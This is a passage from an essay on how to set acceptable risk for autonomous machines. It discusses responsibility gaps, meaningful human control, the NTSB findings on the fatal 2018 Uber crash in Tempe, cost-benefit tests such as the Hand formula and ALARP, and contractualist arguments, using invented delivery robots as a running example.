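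Veluwenkamp has since changed his position slightly. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes splitting it in two. An epistemic responsibility gap is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame, as in the hit-and-run case, and a control misalignment is a fault in how control is distributed. The first concept partly restores the worry about responsibility gaps, because his earlier paper with Hindriks had set aside obstacles of knowledge as shallower than the problem the term was meant to capture. Those obstacles matter to an injured person, who is hardly better off when nobody can identify the culprit than when there is no culprit.

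Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are probably right about most real crashes, where a careful search finds someone who was careless. They haven't shown that the search must always succeed. But a bystander's claim to adequate control doesn't depend on whether it does, since a machine can be too dangerous whether or not anyone will be to blame for what it does.

### Tracking and tracing

A rival test is based on human control over the machine instead of a level of risk. In the debate on autonomous weapons, many governments agreed that humans should keep "meaningful human control", but nobody had a detailed theory of it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives two necessary conditions for such control, called tracking and tracing.

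A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. For example, it would have to register whether there were children in the street. A system can get the right answer today without meeting this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It gave good results, but only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

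Under the tracing condition, at least one human who designs or uses the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and how it may affect the world. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately blame them for its effects. A human's presence isn't enough, because someone whose whole job is to press a button when a light comes on may know far too little to be in control.

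Both conditions can fail even in an organisation of competent people. In one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's cases, the programmers of a weapon know its limits well but don't feel responsible for its use, because they assume the commanders will decide when to deploy it. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon, because nobody has trained them properly. No single person satisfies the tracing condition, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude there is arguably a responsibility gap. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would presumably ask who was supposed to arrange the training.

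The rival tests can lead to different conclusions about the same case. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful human control over it, since the weapon responds to her reasons and she understands what she is doing. Her victims still have a complaint, so third parties must be owed more than meaningful human control. The concept of a control gap fits this case better, at least when defined by risk.

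Tracing does better with a robot that has an excellent record but that nobody understands. Its measured risk may be acceptable, but if a software update or a new street layout made it dangerous, nobody would foresee the danger. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress that tracing requires that there always be people who are able and motivated to prevent the harm, and isn't just a way of finding someone to blame afterwards.

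### The fatal crash in Tempe

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49 (KPBS, 2019), in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the crash from the car's own data. The findings in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), show quite precisely where control was missing.

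The car was doing about 44 mph (71 km/h) when its radar first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the impact and about 350 feet (107 metres) away. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and kept switching between the two until 2.6 seconds before the impact, when it classified her as a bicycle for a while. Each time it changed the label, it discarded her previous positions, so it kept treating her as a new object that was standing still or travelling along the next lane, when she was walking steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian. It had no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

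The software placed Herzberg fully in the car's path and recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but it then held off braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay, called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay was supposed to give the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car didn't alert the operator when the delay began. After that second, the software could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits. Uber had designed it not to brake hard merely to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

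The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, and the brakes could not prioritize between commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own systems on, varying Herzberg's movements in 20 ways. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it may overstate how well Volvo's systems would have performed. However, a British research centre's track test with a dummy and a bicycle also found that the standard car could avoid the collision or slow down a lot before impact.

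The operator was supposed to be the last safeguard. Her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip, and she was looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react, and could have prevented the crash.

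The operator was responsible for her inattention, but it was also predictable. People are bad at watching for the rare failures of a machine that usually works, and they get worse as the machine gets better. The NTSB calls this automation complacency. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. In the autumn of 2017, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, while other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two (Fortune, 2019). Uber had a camera pointing at the operator but rarely checked the footage. When it did, between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Uber therefore knew that its last safeguard sometimes failed, but it had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager to address the problem.

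The following table shows whether each shortfall lay with the machine, the operator or an organisation, and what changed after the crash, according to the NTSB.

| Shortfall | Whose | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The software lost track of Herzberg whenever it relabelled her | Machine | It keeps an object's history when the label changes |
| It did not expect people to cross away from crosswalks | Machine | It treats this as a possible path |
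| It delayed braking in an emergency and would not brake hard just to soften a crash | Machine | Uber removed the delay and allowed hard braking |
| The Volvo's own emergency braking was off | Organisation (Uber) | It stays on, with Uber's radars on another frequency |
| The operator was looking at her phone | Operator | A camera system warns operators who look away and alerts a supervisor |
| One operator per car, with few checks | Organisation (Uber) | Two operators per car |
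| No safety division or safety plan | Organisation (Uber) | A safety department and a plan for managing risk |
| No safety review before testing on public roads | Organisation (Arizona) | Still no such review by November 2019 |

The first three rows place the missing control in the machine, but people had decided how it would track objects and when it would brake. Uber's own simulation suggests that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the crash. The right repair is easier to find after an accident, and Uber also cut its testing speed to 25 mph. But even before Herzberg's death, Uber had a reason to leave the Volvo's automatic braking on, because experimental software might miss somebody.

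These gaps stayed hidden for a long time. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash, but presumably nobody was in the road on most of those trips.

The car clearly failed the tracking test. It should have braked because a person was in the road, but the software's ability to act on that reason depended on where she was crossing. The software relied on the crosswalk roughly as the wolf classifier relied on snow. Tracing is harder to judge. The engineers knew about the braking delay and relied on the operator to cover it, while the operator relied on the car, which is uncomfortably like the case of the programmers and the commanders. On a strict reading, perhaps nobody both understood the whole arrangement and felt answerable for it. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask only that somebody be *in a position* to understand, and Uber's managers surely were. That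 reading makes the condition easy to meet, but it offers little protection, since Herzberg needed somebody who actually did understand.

There was no responsibility gap here either. Like the drunk driver, the operator could do almost nothing with one second left, but she could have put her phone away before she set off. Uber's managers could have kept the second operator or checked the cameras. Herzberg's own conduct doesn't remove their responsibility. She was crossing illegally, and the NTSB found enough methamphetamine in her blood to impair her judgement, but Uber knew that people cross roads in the wrong place every day.

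Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and they charged no engineer or manager. In 2020 they charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. The NTSB also put the operator first, naming her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. That order may be right for explaining this death, but it would be the wrong one for protecting other pedestrians, because an attentive operator that night would not have fixed the software, the disabled brakes or the missing safety plan.

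## Setting the acceptable risk by weighing costs and benefits

When Uber made its test cars wait a second before emergency braking, it accepted a greater chance of hitting somebody in exchange for fewer sudden stops caused by false alarms. Anyone who puts a machine on the street makes trades like this, whether or not they write them down. The most familiar way to judge such a trade is to estimate the value of what is gained and what is lost, and see which is larger.

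Because outcomes are uncertain, analysts compare expected values. They multiply how good or bad each possible outcome would be by its probability and add up the results. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) gives an example from a Google patent. A self-driving car has stopped behind a truck that hides the traffic light, and the software must decide whether to change lanes for a better view. The patent gives hitting a pedestrian a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, which makes a penalty of 1. Losing the view from one camera has a magnitude of 10 and a probability of 10%, which also makes a penalty of 1. The figures are only illustrative, but anyone who uses this method has to decide how many lost camera views are as bad as hitting one pedestrian, which in this example is 10,000.

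For the invented delivery robots, the fix costs 600,000 euros and averts 1.5 serious injuries a year, or 400,000 euros per injury. If averting an injury is worth 1 million euros, the benefit is 1.5 million a year and the company must install the fix. The company may leave it out if averting an injury is worth only 300,000 euros, since the benefit is then 450,000.

Values like these can be based on what people would pay for a small reduction in risk. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains its own value for preventing a death this way in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). A value of £1 million means an average person would pay about £10 to cut their risk of death by 1 in 100,000. By the same logic, valuing an injury at 1 million euros assumes that a blind resident would pay up to 150 euros a year for the fix, which cuts her risk by 150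 in a million. At 300,000 euros, she would pay only 45. Put this way, the higher value doesn't look extravagant. But what people would pay depends on what they have, and she might reasonably object to her budget determining how careful the company has to be.

### The Hand formula

Negligence law has its own version of this reasoning, which comes from Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944, a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor, drifted into a tanker whose propeller made a hole in her, and sank with her cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody knew she was leaking, because the man who was supposed to look after her had left 21 hours earlier. Hand, a federal judge, wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge breaks away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury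 (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable for leaving out a precaution if

B < P × L

Hand put no figures into his formula. He held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, and he added that this person could not be expected to stay on the barge all the time.

A precaution rarely removes the whole risk, so it makes sense to compare its burden with the loss it would avert. For the robots, this gives the same answer as before. *Operational Agency* (2026) applies the formula to AI, with B as the burden of a safer architecture, such as human oversight or a better protocol for what a vehicle does after a collision. It adds that an AI system's own risk assessments could supply the P and L that courts usually have to guess. A delivery company that had calculated its robots' injury rate would have trouble claiming that the injuries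 were unforeseeable.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law also allows costs to be weighed against benefits, but with a bias towards safety. Risks must be made "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Under *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), someone who creates a risk may skip a precaution only if they show that its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples: spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not.

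Costs can therefore exceed benefits and the precaution still be compulsory. HSE has no formula for how large the excess must be. Its nuclear inspectors start from a factor of 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones, so in the low-risk case they would expect a precaution unless it cost more than twice its benefit. This changes the result for the robots:

| Value of averting one injury | Yearly benefit of the fix | Cost ÷ benefit | Must the company install it under the Hand formula? | Under ALARP with a factor of 2? |
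|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 euros | 1,500,000 euros | 0.4 | Yes | Yes |
| 300,000 euros | 450,000 euros | 1.3 | No | Yes |
| 30,000 euros | 45,000 euros | 13.3 | No | No |

The last row is included because "serious" can cover injuries of very different severity. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* values preventing a permanently incapacitating injury at £207,200 and preventing a "serious" injury, one that heals within a few months, at £20,500. These are 2003 prices, equal to roughly 300,000 and 30,000 euros at the exchange rate of the time. A factor of 2 would make the fix compulsory if the robots mostly leave people disabled, but even a factor of 10 wouldn't if they mostly cause broken wrists that heal.

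A British government taskforce on nuclear regulation rejected this bias in November 2025, recommending that the test be what is "proportionate" instead. The law firm Burges Salmon quotes the recommendation, along with a judge who called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the wording of the statute. UK ministers promised in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) to define the term in law for the nuclear industry. Reform was still under way in September 2026, with a deadline of the end of 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026). Some clarifications of how to define risk were more than 90 days late, according to Wangmo's *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026). If "proportionate" came to mean only that benefits must exceed costs, a company in the second row of the table could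 leave out the fix.

The critics have a point when costs and benefits are already weighed fairly, because the money spent on a precaution that costs ten times its benefit could usually prevent more injuries elsewhere. But the company usually does the weighing itself, and the injuries happen to other people, so a bias towards safety seems a reasonable correction.

HSE also limits how much risk any benefit can justify. It treats an annual risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as unacceptable for workers, with rare exceptions. For members of the public who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society", the limit is 1 in 10,000. A risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable", and a risk between these levels is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable. HSE calls these figures guidelines and says the upper limits rarely matter in practice, because most industries keep risks well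 below them.

These figures are for the risk of death, so they do not apply directly to the blind residents' risk of serious injury, which is 200 in a million. Suppose that one serious injury in 20 is fatal. A blind resident's annual risk of death is then 10 in a million, which is in the tolerable range, so the company has to show that the fix would be grossly disproportionate. The average resident's risk would be 0.2 in a million, so a company that reported only the average would appear to be in the lowest band. It is also doubtful whether delivering takeaways serves the wider interest of society as generating electricity does.

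### Counting everyone, and counting delay

The main advantage of weighing costs and benefits is that it counts everyone. A threshold on individual risk favoured tipping the toxic chemical into the river instead of the pond. Comparing expected values avoids this mistake, because the expected number of victims is 0.001 for the pond and 1 for the river, which makes the river a thousand times worse.

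Weighing costs and benefits also helps make protection consistent. If one city department spends 5 million euros to prevent an injury while another refuses to spend 100,000, moving money from the first to the second would prevent more injuries for the same budget. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* recommends common values for this reason, and predicts that they will increase protection in some areas and reduce it in others. Goodall adds that investigators could trace a vehicle's calculations after a crash and adjust the values, which is harder with a learned system whose workings nobody can read.

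Another advantage of weighing costs and benefits is that it includes the harm done by waiting. Suppose a new system would prevent ten serious injuries a year and cause two. Its makers could hold it back for a year and halve the number it causes. The delay would lead to eight more injuries in the first year and prevent one in each year after that, so it would take eight years to offset the extra injuries. If engineers could make the same improvement while the system was running, those injuries would never be offset. Someone who looked only at the people the system injures would miss the harm from delay, which is hard to see because the people it hurts don't know that the system would have saved them.

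The British government makes this argument about nuclear power. It says excessive caution has led to safety upgrades with no health benefit, and points out that the country keeps relying on fossil fuels while reactors are delayed. The Adam Smith Institute's *Britain invented nuclear power. Why did it forget how to build it?*, a polemic by a free-market think tank, blames regulators' incentives. A regulator who approves a design that fails is held responsible, while one who asks for another change faces no penalty for the delay. It wants to scrap ALARP, which seems an overreaction, since the rule already requires regulators to consider cost. But the institute's point about incentives is good, and it applies to anyone who approves AI systems.

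The harm from delaying a system depends on what the system is for. Delaying a machine that prevents injuries can leave people hurt. If the delivery robots were held back until the company installed the fix, residents would mostly just have to get their food another way, though those who find shopping difficult would lose more.

### Disasters and concentrated risks

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hansson raises two objections to judging risks by expected value, the first of which concerns large disasters. A 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies amounts to 0.001 expected deaths, and a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die amounts to 0.0005. Anyone who goes by expected value and counts every death equally must therefore choose the second. Yet it doesn't seem unreasonable to be especially keen to avoid losing fifty people at once.

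A utilitarian can reply that fifty deaths at once may also overwhelm a hospital or devastate a small town, and that these harms count too. These harms would reverse the ranking only if they made the accident more than twice as bad as fifty separate deaths. That is plausible for a chemical plant beside a village, but less so for fifty strangers from different cities. Where there is no such damage, it is hard to answer the utilitarian's point that always avoiding the larger accident in choices like this one would kill twice as many people on average.

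HSE doesn't leave disasters to the sum. It proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if it is likelier than 1 in 5,000 a year. If such an accident killed 50 of a site's 100,000 neighbours, each neighbour's risk at this limit would be only 1 in 10 million a year, well inside the "broadly acceptable" band. A single delivery robot won't kill fifty people, but a faulty update sent to a whole fleet could injure many in one night. (When the possible disaster is human extinction, even a negligible probability can swamp everything else in the sum, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out.)

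Hansson's second objection is about fairness. Suppose we must either expose one person to a 0.9 chance of being killed or expose each of a hundred people to a 0.01 chance. The first option has 0.9 expected deaths and the second has 1, so minimizing expected deaths requires us to choose the first. Many people would find that monstrous, because the second option would give everyone a 99% chance of surviving.

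The economist John Harsanyi's work suggests a reply. He imagined people choosing the rules of their society as if they had an equal chance of being anyone in it. If you had an equal chance of being any of the 101 people here, your risk of death would be about 0.89% under the first option and 0.99% under the second, so you would choose the first. But the person facing the 0.9 chance of death already knows who she is, and telling her that she would have agreed to this before she knew is a weak answer.

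Hansson notes that utilitarians could judge an act by its actual outcome instead of its expected value. But then, if a heavy transport crosses a bridge that had a 50% chance of collapsing, and the bridge holds, the decision not to reinforce it was right. That implication is worse than the one they were trying to avoid.

Goodall suggests a different change, in which the value of a life rises steeply as death becomes more likely. A simple way is to square the probabilities. The one person then counts for 0.81 and the hundred together for 0.01, so we would spare the one. However, squaring also makes the pond and the river exactly equal, although the river's expected toll is a thousand times higher. No single adjustment of this kind seems to protect both individuals from being singled out and crowds from having risks spread thinly across them.

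### When the company does the sum

Even someone who isn't troubled by these objections should worry about who chooses the numbers. Suppose the company values an injury at what it expects to lose in claims and business, say 50,000 euros. The fix then saves 75,000 euros a year and looks far too expensive. In *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, HSE warns that figures covering only one group's costs, such as the employer's, aren't normally suitable on their own for judging what is good for society.

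AI regulation gives companies a lot of room to decide how much risk is acceptable. According to *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026), the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to ensure that the remaining risk is "judged acceptable", while a framework from the US standards institute NIST leaves risk tolerance to organisations, communities and regulators. Developers of the most capable AI models often measure only marginal risk, the difference in risk from some baseline, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that they use different baselines. A developer will look safe if it picks a dangerous enough baseline.

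Profit can also distort the calculation. The question is whether to add the fix, which would prevent 1.5 million euros' worth of injuries for 600,000 if an injury costs 1 million. Suppose the invented fleet earns 5 million euros a year. The company can then say that the benefits of its robots far outweigh the 2 million cost of the two injuries. But this compares the whole fleet with no fleet, and a profitable enough business could use that comparison to excuse leaving out almost any inexpensive fix. Some of the profit may also be money that would otherwise have gone to human couriers, which is no gain to the city as a whole.

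HSE's rules forbid some of these moves. A company can't argue that it is unable to afford a precaution, can't base its estimate on a deluxe version when a standard one would do, and must subtract any savings the precaution brings from its cost. It also has to test how far its conclusion depends on its assumptions. The delivery company would struggle with this requirement, because its case for leaving out the fix fails if an injury is valued at somewhat more than it assumed.

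Forecasts of benefit are harder to check. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) predicts that developers will argue that AI agents will do so much good that even large risks are small by comparison. It warns against trusting developers to forecast the good accurately when their lawyers will say the harm was impossible to predict. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that no society has agreed on how much risk AI may impose, so AI's promoters have filled the gap with talk of an arms race, which makes any delay look intolerable and lowers the standard of safety. Delay does have drawbacks, but a company that appeals to them should have to show who would be hurt by waiting, and how badly.

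Even when costs and benefits are counted honestly, the calculation can leave out who bears the risk. Goodall describes another Google patent, in which a self-driving car travelling between a truck and a small car moves away from the truck, because hitting the small car would do less damage overall. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes and drivers of small cars slightly more, although nobody asked the drivers of small cars to accept the extra risk. The calculation for the delivery robots also leaves out who is injured. If blind residents and wheelchair users suffered all of the injuries instead of half, the fix would still cost 400,000 euros per injury.

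## Setting the acceptable risk by what each exposed person could accept

A blind resident of the invented city could agree with every figure in the cost-benefit calculation and still object to the result, because she faces a hundred times her sighted neighbour's risk so that other people can save 6 euros a year. Under some moral theories, whether a risk is acceptable depends on whether it can be justified to each person the robots endanger, including her.

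### Why individual consent can't be the test

The most direct way to find out what people could accept is to ask them, and to forbid any risk that somebody refuses. This works well enough for surgery, because a patient who says no simply goes without the operation. It doesn't work on a street. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk points out, any resident could then stop anyone else from driving in her town, and people would block one another at every turn. Suppose each of the city's 500,000 residents independently had only a 1 in 100,000 chance of refusing the robots. The chance that everyone agreed would be

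(1 − 1/100,000)^500,000 ≈ 0.007

or less than 1%.

A single refusal would also decide the matter for everyone else, including any customers who find it hard to leave home, because the robots can avoid one resident only by staying off every street she might use. She could hold out for a large payment, however small her risk. Going outdoors does not count as consent, as the Jersey City cyclist's case showed.

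Consent still matters where people can easily refuse, as when a volunteer helps test a robot in a closed car park. On public streets, a workable test must be based on what people have reason to accept rather than what they would agree to.

### Reasonable rejection

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed such a test in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). His theory, contractualism, holds that an act is wrong if every principle allowing it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) somewhat regrets the name because it suggests that morality rests on an agreement, when he thinks it rests on people's reasons. A resident therefore can't block the robots out of spite. Nor would another resident's agreement make the risk acceptable if she agreed only because nobody had told her about the injuries.

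*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) explains how contractualists decide whether it is reasonable to reject a principle. People may object only on their own behalf, so they can't add their complaints together. It is unreasonable to reject a principle because it burdens you if every alternative would burden somebody else much more. Suppose killing Bob would spare ten million people slight discomfort. Bob's complaint is that he would die, while the strongest complaint on the other side is one person's slight discomfort. Killing him is therefore wrong, and it would still be wrong if it spared ten billion people.

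Contractualists do add up burdens that fall on the same person. Scanlon borrows Derek Parfit's pollution example, in which each act shortens people's lives by less than a minute. Nobody has much of a complaint about one such act, but a principle that lets everyone pollute could take years from each person's life. This gives contractualists their own reason to judge the fleet's whole operation instead of single trips. Scanlon also thinks people have strong reason to want security, meaning justified confidence that others won't treat them in certain ways. So she can object to the injuries and also to having to wonder about every robot she hears.

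### Before the injury or after it

The strength of a person's complaint is harder to judge when she will probably come to no harm. Ex ante contractualists, who include Aaron James, Johann Frick and Rahul Kumar, judge people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, and discount each complaint by the probability of the harm. A 1% chance of losing a leg then counts a hundredth as much as losing it. Ex post contractualists consider the person who will be hurt, even though nobody can name her yet, so if somebody will almost certainly lose a leg, her complaint counts in full. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, Scanlon took the ex post view in his 1998 book, but he and most other contractualists now favour the ex ante view or a mixture of the two.

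*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) describes the case in Frick's main argument for the ex ante view. A virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death, so about a thousand children will die. An ex post contractualist compares a death with a paralysed leg and chooses the first vaccine. Frick asks what we would choose for one child, Ann, if we cared only about her. If full health is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, her expected value is 8 with the paralysing vaccine and 9.99 with the risky one. The same is true of every other child. Even if Ann dies, we can say that we did what was best for her, given what we knew.

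Rüger rejects Frick's view but admits that he finds this argument very seductive. But the argument works because the children who run the risk are also the ones who benefit. Leaving the fix out of the robots isn't in the interest of a resident who never orders anything, however small her risk. An ex ante contractualist can therefore no longer justify the risk to her as being for her own good, and has to weigh her discounted complaint against somebody else's benefit.

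The main objection to the ex ante view is that it lets someone impose near-certain harm for a small benefit, so long as the risk is spread across enough people. Sophia Reibetanz gives the case of a hundred workers in a field with an unexploded mine. One other person could disarm it, but she would certainly catch pneumonia. If she leaves it, one worker will suffer an injury ten times as bad. Each worker has a 1% chance of being that person, so each discounted complaint is only a tenth as strong as hers, and the ex ante view permits her to leave the mine. The problem gets worse as more people are exposed. If each of ten million people faces a one in a million chance of death, about ten of them will die, yet no single complaint is any stronger than if only one person faced that risk.

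James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, replies that the mine is a case of easy rescue, in which we shouldn't discount each worker's claim by the exact odds. That gives the right result, but only by dropping the discounting just where it causes trouble. He is more convincing about who must consider small risks. The chance of killing someone on a trip to the shop may be too small for a driver to consider, but an authority that can see the pattern over thousands of trips may have to take it into account when setting the rules, and a company that runs a fleet is in the same position as the authority.

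Other replies limit what the ex ante view permits. Kumar would allow air travel only with proper standards of care and a claim to compensation for anyone hurt. Endörfer also cites Yunmeng Cai, who holds that people can reasonably reject a risk if a similar benefit is available at lower risk. Cai's condition is the most useful of these replies for judging a fleet, because applying it means examining the precautions the company has left out. We must still judge whether a slightly more expensive delivery is a "similar" benefit.

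The ex post view has the opposite problem. Suppose a careful driver kills a man walking his dog. Cars had made the man's life better, but not enough to make up for an early death, and nobody else would lose as much from a ban on driving as he lost by dying. In a large city such a death is bound to happen sooner or later, so it seems that contractualists must ban driving. The same reasoning would rule out most useful activities.

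Endörfer defends the ex post view, saying that it restricts only activities from which we can foresee that somebody will suffer serious harm, and that even these may go ahead if the victims receive nearly full compensation. Where people will die whatever we do, he would let the number of deaths decide, so ambulances may break traffic rules if they kill one pedestrian for every two patients they save. But nobody can compensate a person for dying, and for other deadly activities he largely accepts the ban, suggesting that perhaps planes shouldn't fly over houses. This position is consistent, but few people could live by it, because it might permit ambulances to break traffic rules but would still forbid driving to the beach.

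Another pair of ambulance cases, from Frances Kamm, suggests that neither view is adequate alone. A city could let its ambulances speed, knowing that this saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills. Or it could forbid drivers to brake for a pedestrian in front of them whenever braking would lead to five patients' deaths. Many people accept the first policy and reject the second, although the numbers are the same. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they live under. Something like this seems right for robots. A city might reasonably accept a fleet that will one day injure somebody, but nobody should program a robot not to stop for a person it has detected, even if emergency stops delay other people's dinners.

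### One of the 5,000

A blind resident has a complaint against leaving out the fix because her risk is 200 in a million. To compare her complaint with a customer's complaint about paying for the fix, we use money as a common measure, which is crude but easy to follow. As before, we multiply the risk that the fix removes by the value of avoiding an injury, but the table now also includes the other residents and the city average.

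| Whose risk | Yearly risk the fix removes | Worth to that person, at 1,000,000 euros per injury | At 300,000 euros per injury | Cost to a customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind resident or wheelchair user | 150 in a million | 150 euros | 45 euros | 6 euros |
| City average | 3 in a million | 3 euros | 0.90 euros | 6 euros |
| Everyone else | about 1.5 in a million | about 1.50 euros | about 0.45 euros | 6 euros |

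An ex ante contractualist who considers the blind resident's own risk will require the fix at either value, because the customer's complaint is stronger than hers only if a serious injury is no worse than losing 40,000 euros. But one who considers only the average risk across the city will let the company omit the fix at either value, and would require it only if a serious injury were worse than losing 2 million euros.

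The choice between these figures matters more than the choice between moral theories. At 300,000 euros per injury, the Hand formula let the company leave out the fix, but the blind resident's complaint requires it. At 1 million euros, the Hand formula required the fix, but the average resident's complaint doesn't. Averaging therefore protects people less well than weighing costs and benefits does. It obscures how much risk the most exposed people face, and because contractualists don't add up complaints, the number of people at risk can't make up for this.

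The company might say that it didn't know who was at greater risk, so the average was its best estimate for everyone. Rüger has a case that bears on this excuse. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. He will shoot either at Zeta, whose thin glass won't stop the bullet, or at the other 25, whose thick glass will save their lives but will crack and disfigure them. On a scale from 0 for death to 10 for full health, a disfigured hostage is at 9.5. If you know which box Zeta is in, both kinds of contractualist tell you to spare her. Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is behind the thin glass. Each hostage has an expected value of about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the thin box and about 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so an ex ante contractualist should now let him kill the person in the thin box. Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should matter.

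A company that never checks whom its robots hit keeps itself ignorant of who is most at risk. Frick accepts that ignorance can justify a risk when finding out more would take more than anyone should have to do. The company doesn't have that excuse, because it could sort its injury reports by who was hurt, or test a robot by driving it past a wheelchair in a car park. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints by objective risk instead of by what people know. The company's ignorance would then make no difference, though Rüger doubts that objective probabilities exist. It seems simpler to use the probabilities the company would have had after reasonable enquiries.

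Giving priority to the person with the strongest complaint can also lead to more injuries overall. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, discusses the tension between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. Suppose the company could make only one of two repairs. The first would halve the injuries among blind residents and wheelchair users, preventing one injury every two years. The second would prevent three quarters of the injuries among everyone else, or three every four years. If the repairs cost the same, a cost-benefit analyst would choose the second. An ex ante contractualist would choose the first, because it lowers each person's risk by 100 in a million and the second lowers it by only 1.5 in a million. It seems reasonable to accept one extra injury every four years to halve the worst risk in the city. Choosing the first repair would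 be much harder to defend in a country where the second prevented fifty more injuries a year. John argues that ex ante contractualism matches our intuitions in many cases of this kind but perhaps can't fit all of them.

An ex post contractualist would also require the fix, since a broken hip is much worse than paying 6 euros. She would object even to the repaired fleet unless the company could compensate its victims almost fully, because a broken hip is also worse than having to fetch your own dinner. Her objection applies only if the injury is foreseeable. Endörfer counts a harm as foreseeable when each of *n* people has a chance of roughly 1 in *n* of suffering it, and before the fix the 5,000 most exposed residents are exactly at that level. He describes the probability that somebody will be hurt as "near one", but it is about 63%. The length of the period matters more than this discrepancy,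 because over ten years even the repaired fleet has about a 99% chance of seriously injuring someone in the city. The company therefore can't call the injury unforeseeable if it plans to operate that long.

The repaired fleet is easier to justify on the ex ante view. Avoiding the remaining risk of 50 in a million is worth 50 euros a year to a blind resident at the higher value, and a customer who depends on deliveries could easily lose more than that if the robots disappeared. This seems the better conclusion, provided that the company has looked for other cheap precautions. However, a blind resident who isn't a customer still bears a risk and gets nothing in return.

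### Fair exchange

Hansson's test is whether a risk is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage, so it depends on what people get in return. In the simplest example, two drivers endanger each other and both get to drive. Modern life is too complicated for everyone to exchange the same risk, so Hansson allows exchanges of different kinds of risks and benefits. The risk from one person's car, for example, might be balanced by the risk from another person's wood stove.

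Someone who never uses the robots gets no direct benefit from them, but she does benefit from the wider system, as the Stanford Encyclopedia suggests in discussing an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path and wants nothing to do with aeroplanes. He still benefits from a society in which people may live as they choose, and that freedom would shrink if everyone could forbid activities that put them at slight risk. This is a decent answer to a sighted resident who drives, because his risk from the robots is tiny and he may well impose a greater one on other people by driving.

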